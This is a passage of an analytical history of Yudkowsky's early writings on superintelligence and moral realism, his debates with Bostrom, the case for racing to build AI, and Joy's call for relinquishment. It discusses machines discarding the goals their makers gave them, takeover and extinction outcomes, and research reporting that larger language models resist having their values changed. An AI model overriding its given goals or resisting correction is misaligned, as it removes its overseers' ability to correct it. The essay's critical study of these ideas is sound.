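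Yudkowsky didn't know what the Meaning of Life was, so he adopted the provisional goal of finding out by creating something more intelligent than himself. He thought a Power could follow the same reasoning.

The chains might not end in any justification. Sullivan told Yudkowsky that he expected no answer to why the universe exists or what life is for. Even if every chain ended in a goal that justified itself, they need not all end in the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not everyone has the same mother. Yudkowsky argued that a real justification would apply to every mind, as a correct explanation of consciousness would, but this describes what he was looking for without showing that it exists.

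Sullivan also asked how Yudkowsky could assume that a Power which found the Meaning would be ethical, when he didn't know what the Meaning was. Yudkowsky had already included the condition that the Meaning must be able to override whatever goals the machine started with. In most of his later work on the subject, he tried to show that it could.

### Why reasons might outlast orders

In *Singularity Analysis*, which he wrote in 1998 partly to answer Max More's doubts about how fast a machine could improve itself, Yudkowsky gave the argument its fullest form. It has three premises:

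1. Questions of morality are questions of truth. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
2. When a mind rewrites itself, it keeps truths more reliably than goals that somebody simply gave it.
3. A superintelligence will have rewritten itself many times.

He concluded that a superintelligence would eventually lose the goals its makers had given it and act on what is right.

Yudkowsky defended the claim about rewriting by arguing that a mind can recover a lost goal only if it has reasons for that goal. If a machine rewrites itself 500 times, with a 1 percent chance each time of accidentally dropping any given goal, an arbitrary goal has a less than 1 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of surviving every rewrite. A goal that the machine can work out again from its other beliefs may disappear just as often, but the machine restores it at the next rewrite, so the chance that the goal is in place at any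 moment is about 99 percent.

This argument assumes that the machine doesn't protect its arbitrary goals. But a machine that wants to make people happy has a good reason to keep that goal, since fewer people will be happy if it doesn't. Before switching to a new version of itself, it can check that the new version still has the goal. If this reduces the risk of losing the goal to one in a million per rewrite, the goal has a 99.95 percent chance of surviving 500 rewrites.

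Yudkowsky couldn't say how intelligent a mind must be before the reasoned goals were certain to win. He guessed that there was an 85 percent chance such a point existed, at least for machines that people could design, and that even without one the reasoned goals were nearly certain to win in practice. His main evidence was that slightly more intelligent people have a long tradition of substituting their own goals for evolution's. They do, but they choose very different goals. For example, a monk and a professional gambler may both have given up the chance of children but agree about little else.

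Yudkowsky considered it barely plausible that superintelligences would end up with arbitrary goals that people had programmed into them, but he warned that the attempt was "incredibly dangerous and must not be tried". He feared what might happen to a machine while it was losing those goals. In 1999 he told Bostrom that even a conflict of priorities between a programmed goal and the machine's own version of it might drive the machine insane.

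Yudkowsky called his rule against arbitrary goals the Prime Directive. The writer Damien Broderick objected that no limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary or untruthful. Yudkowsky answered that the rule might be impossible to follow perfectly, but that nobody should break it on purpose. He put it more bluntly as "No damn coercions and no damn lies". He also called for careful checking and for warning the machine that it was fallible, but otherwise thought people should let it make up its own mind.

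### Two machines redesign their goals

In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) illustrated the difference with two imaginary machines of almost identical design. He named one after Bostrom and gave it the goal of maximizing joy, without giving it a reason. He named the other after himself and gave it no such goal. It reasoned that if anything is good, joy is more likely to be good than pain, and acted on that conclusion. At first, the two machines would make nearly the same choices.

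Then each machine redesigns its goal system. Yudkowsky had realised that day that a goal is a convenient way to store a conclusion, so that a mind needn't work it out again in every situation. He expected a clever machine to notice this too and replace its stored goals with something more flexible. His own machine would translate its reasons into the new system and carry on with a few changes of priority. Bostrom's machine would find an order but no reasons for it. It might mistake the order for a leftover from the old design and drop it. If it kept running, it might then assemble new goals from whatever it happened to know, though nobody had prepared its knowledge for that purpose.

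This is sensible engineering advice. A cook who knows why a recipe leaves the dough for two hours can adapt it to a hot kitchen instead of just obeying it. Yudkowsky accepted that his machine could still fail. If it didn't think the redesign through, it would lose its chain of reasoning and shut down. He also admitted that a competent designer would have made either machine ask for advice before it changed its goals.

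But reasons make a goal durable even if they are bad. Astrology has lasted for more than two thousand years, partly because its practitioners can use one part of it to explain another part's failures. A programmer could give a machine an argument for covering the world with paperclips, Bostrom's later example of a pointless goal, whose parts supported each other equally well. The goal would then survive the redesign for all the reasons Yudkowsky gave. Its survival would be evidence that it was right only if the machine could also recognise a bad moral argument, and the story doesn't explain how it could.

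### Acting as if something matters

Yudkowsky's machine would have to act before it knew what was good, so he proposed an interim goal. In *SITE*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished design for a self-improving AI that included a section on how such goals would work. He summarised the reasoning for Bostrom in February 1999.

The machine starts without any goals and considers two possibilities: either at least one goal has some value, or none has. Let *p* be the probability that at least one does, and *V*(*A*) the value of an act *A* in that case. If nothing has value, every act is worth 0. The expected value of *A* is therefore

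*p* × *V*(*A*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*(*A*).

The machine prefers *A* to another act *B* whenever *V*(*A*) is greater than *V*(*B*). The size of *p* doesn't affect this preference, as long as *p* is not zero. The machine has to act as if something matters, but it doesn't have to believe that anything does. A walker lost in a forest can reason in the same way. If there is no road, it doesn't matter which way she goes, so she should choose her direction on the assumption that there is one.

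Here is the argument with invented numbers, for someone who thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that anything has value:

| What happens | Worth if something has value | Worth if nothing has value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build a superintelligence, and it discovers the good and acts on it | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| People build a superintelligence, and it fails to do so | −100 | 0 | −10 |
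| People build nothing | 20 | 0 | 2 |

A superintelligence that discovers the good and acts on it is worth five times as much as building nothing, whether the chance that anything has value is 90 percent or 1 percent. But people can't choose that outcome directly, so the decision depends on the chance of success, *q*, as it does with Good's docile machine. If anything has value, building the machine is worth 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*), which is more than the 20 for building nothing only if *q* is above 60 percent.

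The unstated premise is that *q* is high, which requires the machine to be likely both to discover the good and to act on it. If it has a 75 percent chance of discovering the good, and a 75 percent chance of acting on it once discovered, *q* is only about 56 percent, and people should not build the machine. Yudkowsky's reasoning removes the need to settle whether anything matters, but it doesn't raise either chance.

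A machine that assumes some goal is right still has to work out which one. Yudkowsky compared choice to a heat engine, which runs on a difference in temperature. He thought a mind could run on differences in how likely things were to be good, and that joy was more likely to be good than pain. But a machine without any preferences has no obvious reason to think so. If it considers joy and pain equally likely to be good, the two cancel and its choices tie again. The designer has to give it an initial bias, as Yudkowsky did when he set up his imaginary machine to favour joy.

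He also left out the possibility that things matter to people without mattering objectively. Death would then be bad for anyone who wants to live, even if no fact about the universe makes it so. The choices wouldn't tie, so this case should count in the decision. In March 1999 Yudkowsky separated interim goals from objective morality. The machine would assume only that one option was "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI". This lets the machine choose even if morality is subjective, but it removes the reason for trusting its choice, because what is correct to the AI might be terrible for everyone else. By September 2000 he thought that programmers could also give an AI default goals, in case life turned out to have no objective meaning.

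### Atoms, value and forced upgrades

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky reduced humanity's prospects to three questions about superintelligences. Do they need our atoms, or do they have all the power and matter they could use? Do they consider people valuable? If so, would they upgrade people to superintelligence by force? He worked out what would happen to people in each case:

| Need our atoms? | Value people? | Upgrade by force? | What happens to people |
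|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Doesn't arise | They die |
| Yes | Yes | Efficiency decides | They become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient, though perhaps only the "valuable" part of them survives |
| No | Yes | Yes | They become superintelligences whether they want to or not |
| No | Yes | No | They live in a simulated world until they are ready to grow up |
| No | No | Doesn't arise | The superintelligences leave them alone, or give them all the computing capacity they want |

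Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and wrote that the arguments changed from month to month. He concluded that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. If the two answers to each question were equally likely, there would be a one in four chance that everyone would die.

If a superintelligence acts on moral truth, as Yudkowsky's theory holds, it will consider people valuable only if they really are. A superintelligence that killed everyone for their atoms would then be making no mistake, and its values would not be bad. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion himself in his contribution to the 1998 debate about Vinge's essay, writing that anyone superintelligences exterminated would agree with their reasons if intelligent enough to follow them.

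### Good, but not for us

In 1996 Yudkowsky told Sullivan that the Powers "won't knock us off", because he believed that human lives had meaning. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would keep them from taking people apart for spare atoms, since simple efficiency might require it. He said he could accept a painful death as his only reward, even if the people he loved and the rest of humanity died too. He asked whether it was so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater, since it was certain to die out within a billion years anyway.

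Yudkowsky now called the future good if it was whatever a superintelligence would correctly judge to be right, whereas most people mean a future in which people do well. He admitted that a good future in his sense might include human extinction, so his confidence that the outcome would be good did not imply that humans would survive. He remained just as committed to bringing about the Singularity, and thought his commitment would hardly change if the probabilities of such outcomes varied between 0 and 90 percent. Moravec had at least expected humanity's heirs to preserve its culture, but on Yudkowsky's view superintelligences would keep it only if it turned out to be worth keeping.

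In January 1999, Yudkowsky explained that by "objective morality" he meant some unknown thing that roughly corresponds to people's goals and also motivates superintelligences. Calling superintelligences "ethical" now gave little assurance, because they are trivially moral if morality is by definition what motivates them. He still had to prove that what motivates them also corresponds to people's goals. Already by 1998, he could no longer rule out that their motive would have nothing to do with what people care about.

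Bostrom pressed Yudkowsky on this point in March 1999. Yudkowsky had said he would not let "a bunch of selfish, badly programmed" machines less intelligent than people wipe out humanity, because human beings might have intrinsic moral value. Bostrom replied that he didn't want machines more intelligent than people to wipe him out either. Yudkowsky answered that he was content to let superhuman minds make their own judgements, but would actively oppose any attempt to exterminate humanity. He reasoned that anything intelligent enough to exterminate humanity without risking a horrible mistake would succeed despite his opposition.

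Yudkowsky's resistance would be a kind of test that only a sufficiently intelligent machine could pass. But it would test the machine's power, and a machine clever enough to defeat him could still be wrong about whether humanity should live.

### A robot with a list

Bostrom had objected to the whole argument from the start. He pointed out that a being with a fundamental value doesn't want to change it, because it would judge the change by that same value. When another member of the list, Billy Brown, suggested that a machine might improve its goals, Bostrom asked what standard it would use to call the result an improvement.

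In a message to Yudkowsky, Bostrom illustrated this with RatioBot, a robot that moves around on a computer screen. RatioBot has a long list that gives a numerical value to each possible state of its world. It simulates every sequence of ten moves, looks up the value of the state each would lead to, and carries out the best one. A cleverer model, RatioBot II, plans further ahead. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million sequences of ten moves but more than a trillion sequences of twenty, so RatioBot II can't try them all and sets itself subgoals instead. It has goals that RatioBot lacked and gets better results, but it uses the same list of values.

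RatioBot shows that a machine can become more intelligent without changing its fundamental values, but not that an advanced AI would be built this way. RatioBot cannot read its own list or consider where the numbers came from, and the machine Yudkowsky had in mind would do both.

Yudkowsky thought people changed their fundamental values all the time, for instance when they changed religion. He said his own had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom answered that values could change without anyone rationally choosing it, as they do at puberty, and that people are often wrong about which of their values are fundamental. Bostrom has a point, but if he counts every value a person gives up for a reason as not really fundamental, no example could prove him wrong.

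Bostrom also thought "do what is right" sounded much like "do what is the best thing to do", which is vacuous. Yudkowsky replied that the goal did affect his choices, because he would stop working for the Singularity if he thought it was wrong. But he already had opinions about right and wrong, and a machine without any would get no guidance from the instruction. When Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom thought his own values were *true*, Bostrom said he could call them morally far superior to Hitler's, but he didn't understand what it meant to call them true. Yudkowsky's argument depended on the idea that values can be true.

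Bostrom proposed giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value, whether or not there was an objective morality they would discover. If they were sure to discover one, he argued, this would be safe because a machine that found something better would change its values anyway. If there was no objective morality, or the machine failed to find it, the respect for human rights would protect people. Yudkowsky said he could accept this, though he would be happier if programmers got the same result by giving the machine the right knowledge. He had already used a similar argument against Bostrom, saying that if Bostrom was right that no mind wants to change its fundamental values, there was no need for safeguards to stop it from changing them.

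Bostrom and Yudkowsky each consider what happens if the other is wrong. Leaving out the safeguards, as Yudkowsky proposes, lets the machine correct a value that its programmers got wrong. Both arguments have some merit, but only Bostrom's default protects people if Yudkowsky's moral realism is false and there is no morality for the machine to discover.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

In 2012 Bostrom generalized his objection into the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that almost any level of intelligence could go together with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that high capability in a trained AI system doesn't guarantee that the system will aim at human welfare, or even at "the objective moral good".

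On this version of the thesis, Yudkowsky's argument could fail even if moral truths exist and a superintelligence would know them all, because knowing a moral truth doesn't necessarily motivate anyone to act on it. A man who cheats his elderly aunt may know that it's wrong. Similarly, a superintelligence might know more about ethics than anyone else and use that knowledge only to predict what people will disapprove of.

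Some philosophers would reply that the man doesn't sincerely judge his conduct wrong unless he feels at least some pull against it. But any pull he felt was evidently too weak to stop him. And if real moral judgement includes this pull, a machine can't acquire that judgement just by collecting facts. It would need a mind that can be motivated by facts about right and wrong, and someone would have to explain why intelligence alone would produce such a mind.

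The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible and leaves open what is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges it on likelihood, calling stories about paperclip machines "highly unrealistic" because they separate intelligence completely from values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair objection to treating an animal's intelligence and values as unconnected. It doesn't help Yudkowsky's argument much, because the needs of survival have also produced wasps whose young eat living caterpillars. He also expected intelligent minds to discard the values evolution had given them, so the idea that intelligence can't do without those values gives him little support.

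### What moral realists can answer

*Against Coercion* (2026) revives the hope that machines will discover morality, and compares moral truths with mathematical ones. Mathematicians on two planets with no contact between them would both find that there is no largest prime number, because they would be studying the same thing. If moral truths are real in this way, people and AI have "a decent chance" of agreeing about them. A machine that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the right values even if its designers wanted different ones.

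Realists can strengthen this reply by questioning what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is roughly skill at finding the means to an end. People also think about ends, and some do it better than others. A woman who has spent thirty years getting rich, for example, may ask whether it was worth it. A machine that surpassed people at nearly every kind of thinking should surpass them at this kind too. If the woman concludes that she has overwhelming reason to change her life but does nothing, it is natural to call this irrational, and a superintelligence should be less irrational than she is.

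There is also a practical reason to expect machines to think about which goals to pursue. Human goals are too complicated for programmers to write out in full, so a machine will have to learn them in order to share them. To learn which goals are worth pursuing, it may have to weigh reasons for and against different ones, which is at least the beginning of ethical thought.

This is a serious reply, and it shows that the orthogonality thesis doesn't settle what a very intelligent machine would probably want. But a machine could learn human goals by predicting what its teachers would say, without evaluating whether they were right. Even if intelligence includes wisdom about ends, engineers might build a machine that was superhuman only at finding means. Realists could refuse to call it a superintelligence, but that wouldn't make it less able to outwit them. *Against Coercion* argues that people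 deserve praise and blame only because they can break moral rules. A machine that was a moral agent in this sense could break them too, so the argument doesn't guarantee that it would behave well.

### Do more capable models have better values?

Language models now provide some evidence about how values change with ability. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested models' preferences between states of the world. Larger models were more decisive, and more consistent when a comparison was reworded. Their choices also fitted a utility function better. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a model fits it well if it nearly always chooses the higher-numbered outcome.

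This is roughly what Yudkowsky might have expected if growing intelligence removes contradictions. But coherent values can still be bad, since a miser who always prefers more money to less is consistent. *Institutional AI* (2026), summarising research of this kind, reports that some models valued their own well-being above that of people in certain contexts and valued human lives differently in different places. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed. That fits better with Bostrom's view that a mind wants to keep its values than with Yudkowsky's expectation that it would question the ones it was given.

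The models' values may also be less coherent than they seem. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that fitting numbers to a fixed set of answers isn't enough to show coherence, because real values should also carry over to new cases. It tested this with 100 "ladders", each a series of statements that differ by degrees. If a model values saving lives, saving a hundred people should win more comparisons against 30 other statements than saving ten does. The results cast doubt on whether the models had coherent values at all. The smallest model scored 58.2 percent when it reasoned before answering. Of two larger versions that answered without reasoning, the smaller scored 54.1 percent and the larger 41.3 percent. Reasoning seems to have helped more than size. This gives some support to the idea that reflection makes values more orderly, but it doesn't show that reflection makes them right.

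Other researchers are more hopeful. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which compares the decisions of fictional machines with those of real models, concludes that general intelligence "naturally yields common sense" and that this makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that language models understand morality well enough to be much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. That is a good reason to doubt the old picture of a brilliant machine that takes every order literally. But it is weak evidence against the orthogonality thesis, because well-behaved models don't show that an intelligent machine with bad goals is impossible.

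None of these findings can show whether a machine would discover morality by itself. Language models learn from human writing, much of it about right and wrong, and companies then train them to behave acceptably. A model that gives a wise answer may be repeating wisdom it has read. The evidence would be stronger if several models with different training all reached a moral conclusion that their training had discouraged, and could defend it with new arguments. Even then, Sullivan's question from 1996 would remain, because a model that had found the right answer might not act on it.

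## The Singularitarians and the case for speed

Yudkowsky's theory that a superintelligence would find the right goals gave people a reason to want one. From 1999 he also tried to organise people to build one and argued that they had to hurry.

### From believing to working

The Extropian Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for people who believed in the concept of a Singularity. By that definition, even someone who expected superintelligence and dreaded it could be a Singularitarian. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined the word to mean someone who works for the Singularity as an event, rather than someone who believes in the idea.

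He measured activism on a scale where helping when a chance came along counted as 25 percent, looking for chances as 50, and planning and creating them as 80. He admitted that for many members activism might "consist simply of waiting for something to do".

Others later broadened the meaning of "Singularitarian" again. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* reports that some people now apply the word to anyone who predicts a Singularity. It adds that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps jokingly, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

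Yudkowsky published the Principles on 1 January 2000, but the surviving text is a revision of 19 April 2001. By then he had begun to write about Friendly AI, which some passages mention, so the text is an imperfect guide to his views in January 2000.

### What Singularitarians had to accept

Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian by four principles: Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism. Under "Singularity", he allowed people to disagree about what the event would be like. He thought someone who expected only very fast economic growth should probably divide their efforts in much the same way as someone who expected every human being to become a superintelligence. This is doubtful, because a person who expects a mind powerful enough to destroy everyone has more reason to spend time on precautions than one who expects an economic boom.

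Ultratechnology requires Singularitarians to treat the Singularity as a natural event with technological causes. Globalism requires them to want a Singularity for everyone. A woman who wants to be the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind is working for a Singularity, but Yudkowsky would not call her a Singularitarian. A Singularitarian may be entirely selfish, provided she is willing to share whatever fate she expects for most people, even if that fate is extermination.

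This rules out a plot by a few people to make themselves gods, but it does little to protect everybody else. People who share a danger with others may still take more risk than the others want.

The other principles describe opinions that most members held. Apotheosis is the hope that every human being could live forever and keep growing in mind and character. Yudkowsky wrote that this could never be promised, and that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people. Under Solidarity, he explained why he thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. Nonsuppression is the principle that members should not try to stop other people's technologies.

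### Why hurry?

Yudkowsky argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, so people could only choose which came first. He expected the superweapon to come from nanotechnology, in Drexler's sense of tiny self-copying machines that build things atom by atom. He thought its development would inevitably lead to a very short global war, whereas a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Meanwhile about 150,000 people were dying every day, and he thought any attempt to delay the research would drive it into secrecy.

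The choice between a superweapon and a superintelligence matters only if the superintelligence would prevent the war. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) included this in his goal, which was the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. But a mind that could disarm every army on Earth could also defeat them all, so it would itself be a superweapon unless it had good aims. Yudkowsky also argued that no species can stay at human-level intelligence forever, because somebody would alter a brain or write an AI within a thousand years, whatever the safeguards. That is a reason to expect superintelligence eventually, but it doesn't show that anyone should build it by 2010.

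The urgency came from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort and no other advance intervened. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He had given nanotechnology a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, but recent breakthroughs had led him to move the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. At the current rate, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology. He thought money and programmers could speed up AI, but that uploading was too far off to arrive before nanotechnology. An AI finished in 2010 would have had only an even chance of arriving first, which helps explain why he preferred 2005.

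He was less sure how the war would start. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limits that made their use unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack these limits. He expected governments to use the new weapons at once, for blackmail or attack. But he admitted that he found it difficult to visualise the steps and could find no account of what the technology would be able to do at each stage, so his forecast, on which much depended, had little support.

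By December 2026 neither the nanotechnology nor the war had arrived. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres writes that one of Yudkowsky's failed predictions was that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. The Plan is more cautious than that, since it gives odds and allows that progress might be slower. Even so, the mistake removes the main reason for haste, because if the deadline was decades later than Yudkowsky thought, people had that much longer to make the machine safe.

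He claimed only that intelligence "can have conscience" and that people could rely on it not to be "blindly destructive". A superintelligence might still destroy people deliberately. He had argued elsewhere that it would discover moral truth, but without that argument, the possibility of a conscience doesn't make the machine safer than the weapon. A weapon also does nothing until someone uses it, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

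Yudkowsky worried that if law-abiding countries banned AI research, only rogue states and terrorists would carry it on, in secret. This is a reasonable objection to a ban that only some countries enforce, but it doesn't apply to a laboratory that chooses to wait while it tests its own machine. A ban would also have driven research underground partly because people like Yudkowsky intended to take it there. In the Plan, he wanted the project to be ready to move to Australia or China if America restricted AI, and he suggested preparing for the programmers to work anonymously and exchange encrypted code.

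### What a year's delay would have to achieve

The simplest reason for speed was that 150,000 people died each day. That is about 55 million a year, or 0.9 percent of the six billion then living. All four of Yudkowsky's grandparents were alive when he wrote the Principles, and he wanted them to live until the Apotheosis.

Suppose a superintelligence that goes well would end death immediately, and one that goes badly would kill everyone. Suppose also that someone will certainly build it, either now or in a year, and that only the lives of people already alive count, all equally. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *D* the number who die during the year, *p* the risk of extinction if the machine is built now, and *d* the amount by which a year of safety work reduces that risk. Building now leaves (1 − *p*)*N* people alive on average. Building a year later leaves (1 − *p* + *d*)(*N* − *D*).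 Waiting saves more lives if

*d* > (1 − *p*) × *D*/(*N* − *D*),

which is about 0.92 percentage points multiplied by the chance that the machine would have gone well anyway. The last column below adds an invented 2 percent chance that a nanotechnological war kills everyone during the year of waiting.

| Risk if built now | Reduction needed in a year | Reduction needed with a 2 percent risk of war |
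|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.91 points | More than the whole risk |
| 10 percent | 0.83 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 percent | 0.46 points | 1.5 points |
| 90 percent | 0.09 points | 0.3 points |

The required reduction falls as the risk rises because more of the people who die during the year would have died in the disaster anyway. How long to wait depends on how quickly research makes the machine safer. If each year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, waiting is worthwhile for two years when the risk starts at 10 percent and for seventeen when it starts at 50 percent.

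These figures leave out everyone not yet born. If extinction would also prevent 99 future lives for each person now alive, the necessary reduction is about a hundred times smaller, less than 0.01 points a year. Almost any useful safety work would then justify waiting, unless waiting brought other dangers.

Yudkowsky gave no such calculation for delay. The Plan describes how to choose an action by multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value, but he said he had never done the arithmetic, because rough magnitudes gave clear enough advice. Rough magnitudes don't settle the question of delay, because the answer changes with the risk from the machine, the risk of war, and whether future people count. His confidence that speed was right depended mostly on the risk of war.

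Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has revived the argument from mortality, citing 170,000 deaths a day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 if it is built and they survive, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). This threshold assumes that the only alternative to building it now is never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay in his model is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He counts only people who already exist, and notes that very long delays could be best if future generations count too, as he found in earlier work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI in present circumstances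 "abhorrent".

### The Shiva-Singularity

In the Principles, Yudkowsky considered what people should do if they somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them. He called this outcome a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and wrote that it "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". As in 1998, he could accept that humanity might die in creating "something better". Such a death now seemed to him much less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He found it far less attractive than Apotheosis, but he thought the best available action might not be a good one. He also recommended thinking about the possibility openly to make it less frightening.

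Old age kills people one at a time and leaves their children alive, so extinction would not be just an ordinary death with a better purpose, as his comparison suggests. A woman of 80 might give up her last few years for a cause she believes in, while her granddaughter of six would lose perhaps 75 years and any children of her own. Extinction would also destroy most of what gives other people's deaths a point, such as families and unfinished work that someone else could take over.

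It also isn't clear by what standard the machine would be "something better". If it only knows more and thinks faster, many people would deny that this makes up for their deaths. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity *could* share the goal, which could be true even if almost nobody wanted to.

The passage fits poorly with the rest of the case for speed, in which the nanotechnology race and the 150,000 daily deaths matter because people want to live. Someone who accepts the Shiva-Singularity could be convinced that a superintelligence would be unsafe and still go on building it.

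### A plan for 2010

Yudkowsky dated the idea for the Plan to the early hours of 28 April 1999, when he noted that he might be able to map out the whole path to the Singularity. He announced the finished Plan to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, the day he published the Principles. The Plan was about 400 kilobytes long and had a target date of 2010.

He thought no single team could afford to write a mind, so volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software, as others had developed the Linux operating system. The first versions would do the useful but dull work of helping programmers find mistakes. He thought an AI that could perceive code directly, as he had imagined in 1998, would be worth a lot of money, so companies would adopt it and pay to improve it. Once it could improve programs, it could begin to improve itself. Finally, a small team would run a seed AI, one able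 to redesign itself, on rented supercomputers.

Much of this existed only in his notes. The project needed a new programming language, Flare, for which he had half a megabyte of notes but no finished design. He cheerfully accused himself of "aggravated vaporware". He estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep going for three years. If nanotechnology came first, he wanted survival stations in space so that some people would live to try again.

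Yudkowsky correctly predicted that AI would help programmers long before it surpassed people at everything, but he was wrong about how it would become able to. He thought that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would not be enough, and that success would take a tremendous amount of original programming. The abilities of the systems that now write code came mostly from training fairly simple networks using enormous amounts of text and computing power.

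The Plan also called for a nonprofit institute. Yudkowsky was "extremely reluctant" to be its founder because he wanted to write the AI and thought other people had better personalities for running an organisation. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). It was based in Atlanta, and its goal, according to New Statesman (2025), was to create a transhuman AI.

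By 1 September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the Plan obsolete. He now believed that a seed AI might need far fewer resources, so a private team could build it without an AI industry. The Institute dropped the open-source method, at least for the time being. This made it harder for outsiders to repurpose the program, but it also left fewer people able to find mistakes in it. In 2001 the Institute gained charitable status. Yudkowsky wrote in the Foresight Institute announcement *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the Singularity Institute was analysing seed AI and "goal architectures for benevolence". The Singularity Institute started work on the Flare language that July and cancelled it in 2003.

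### Kurzweil's book and Joy's call to stop

While the Singularitarians were writing for a few mailing lists, a much larger public met similar ideas in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil was an inventor known for the first machine that read aloud to blind people. His book described a future in which people become nearly immortal by merging with their technology.

Kurzweil's confidence came from his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological change speeds up over time. He thought its pace was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. That figure is right if each decade is counted at its final pace, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years. Counting each decade at its starting pace gives half that total.

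Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 and read part of the book before it came out. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote in *Wired* that the book had alarmed him. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and explodes once, but a small group with the right knowledge might one day release something that spreads by itself. Joy found more reasons for alarm in Moravec's *Robot*.

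Joy reported that Kurzweil, an optimist, gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy recalled that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Kurzweil's estimate allows for a risk of nearly one in two, more than 150,000 times as high.

Joy concluded that people should give up research that was too dangerous, a policy he called relinquishment. He cited as precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the international treaty that followed in 1972. He wanted an oath for scientists and a system of inspections, and acknowledged that inspecting commercial laboratories would mean some loss of privacy. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly continued to develop such weapons on a huge scale.

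Joy and Yudkowsky both believed that nanotechnology could kill everyone, but while Joy wanted to stop its development, Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence before it arrived. Yudkowsky explained his refusal even to slow nanotechnology down in his Nonsuppression principle. He published the first version of the Principles before Joy's article, though the surviving text is later. He argued that a ban would leave the technology to criminals and hostile governments, and that a law against nanotechnology would lead to laws against AI. He accepted efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, as with nuclear weapons, but called stopping their development suicide.

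He also compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides each gain by attacking the other but both end up worse off than if neither had. Some people love nanotechnology and fear AI, others the reverse, and if each group sabotages the other, neither gets what it wants. But this is a prisoner's dilemma only if both groups would rather have both technologies than neither, and someone who thinks AI will destroy the world would prefer neither. The comparison works only if someone else would build the machines anyway, so the argument again depends on the claim that bans fail.

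Yudkowsky's last argument was that people can't be trusted to know which technologies to suppress. He compared trying to steer the future this way to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". That is a fair warning to anyone who wants to ban a technology, but it applies equally to someone who proposes to accelerate one technology past all the others because of a forecast about a war he can't describe.

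Joy's other critics made similar points. More (2000), in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, called relinquishment unethical and denied that it would help people survive. Hal Finney, a member of the Extropian list, quoted a message in which Brian Atkins, another member, suggested that accelerating the Singularity might be an alternative to relinquishment. Finney thought Joy had confused matters by grouping three technologies that threaten people in very different ways. But *Wired* printed replies from 85 readers, and *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to the list, noted with disappointment that most were favourable to him.

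In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) took a position between them. He agreed that the dangers were real and that banning a whole field would push it underground. But he supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against machines that can copy themselves in the wild. In one design, each machine would need to get its copying instructions from a central server, so an escaped machine could not multiply. This answers Yudkowsky's best point, because researchers could give up one dangerous design without giving up nanotechnology.

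Yudkowsky later changed his views more than Kurzweil did. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, called for a global ban on advanced AI, including research into better algorithms.

### Was it a religion?

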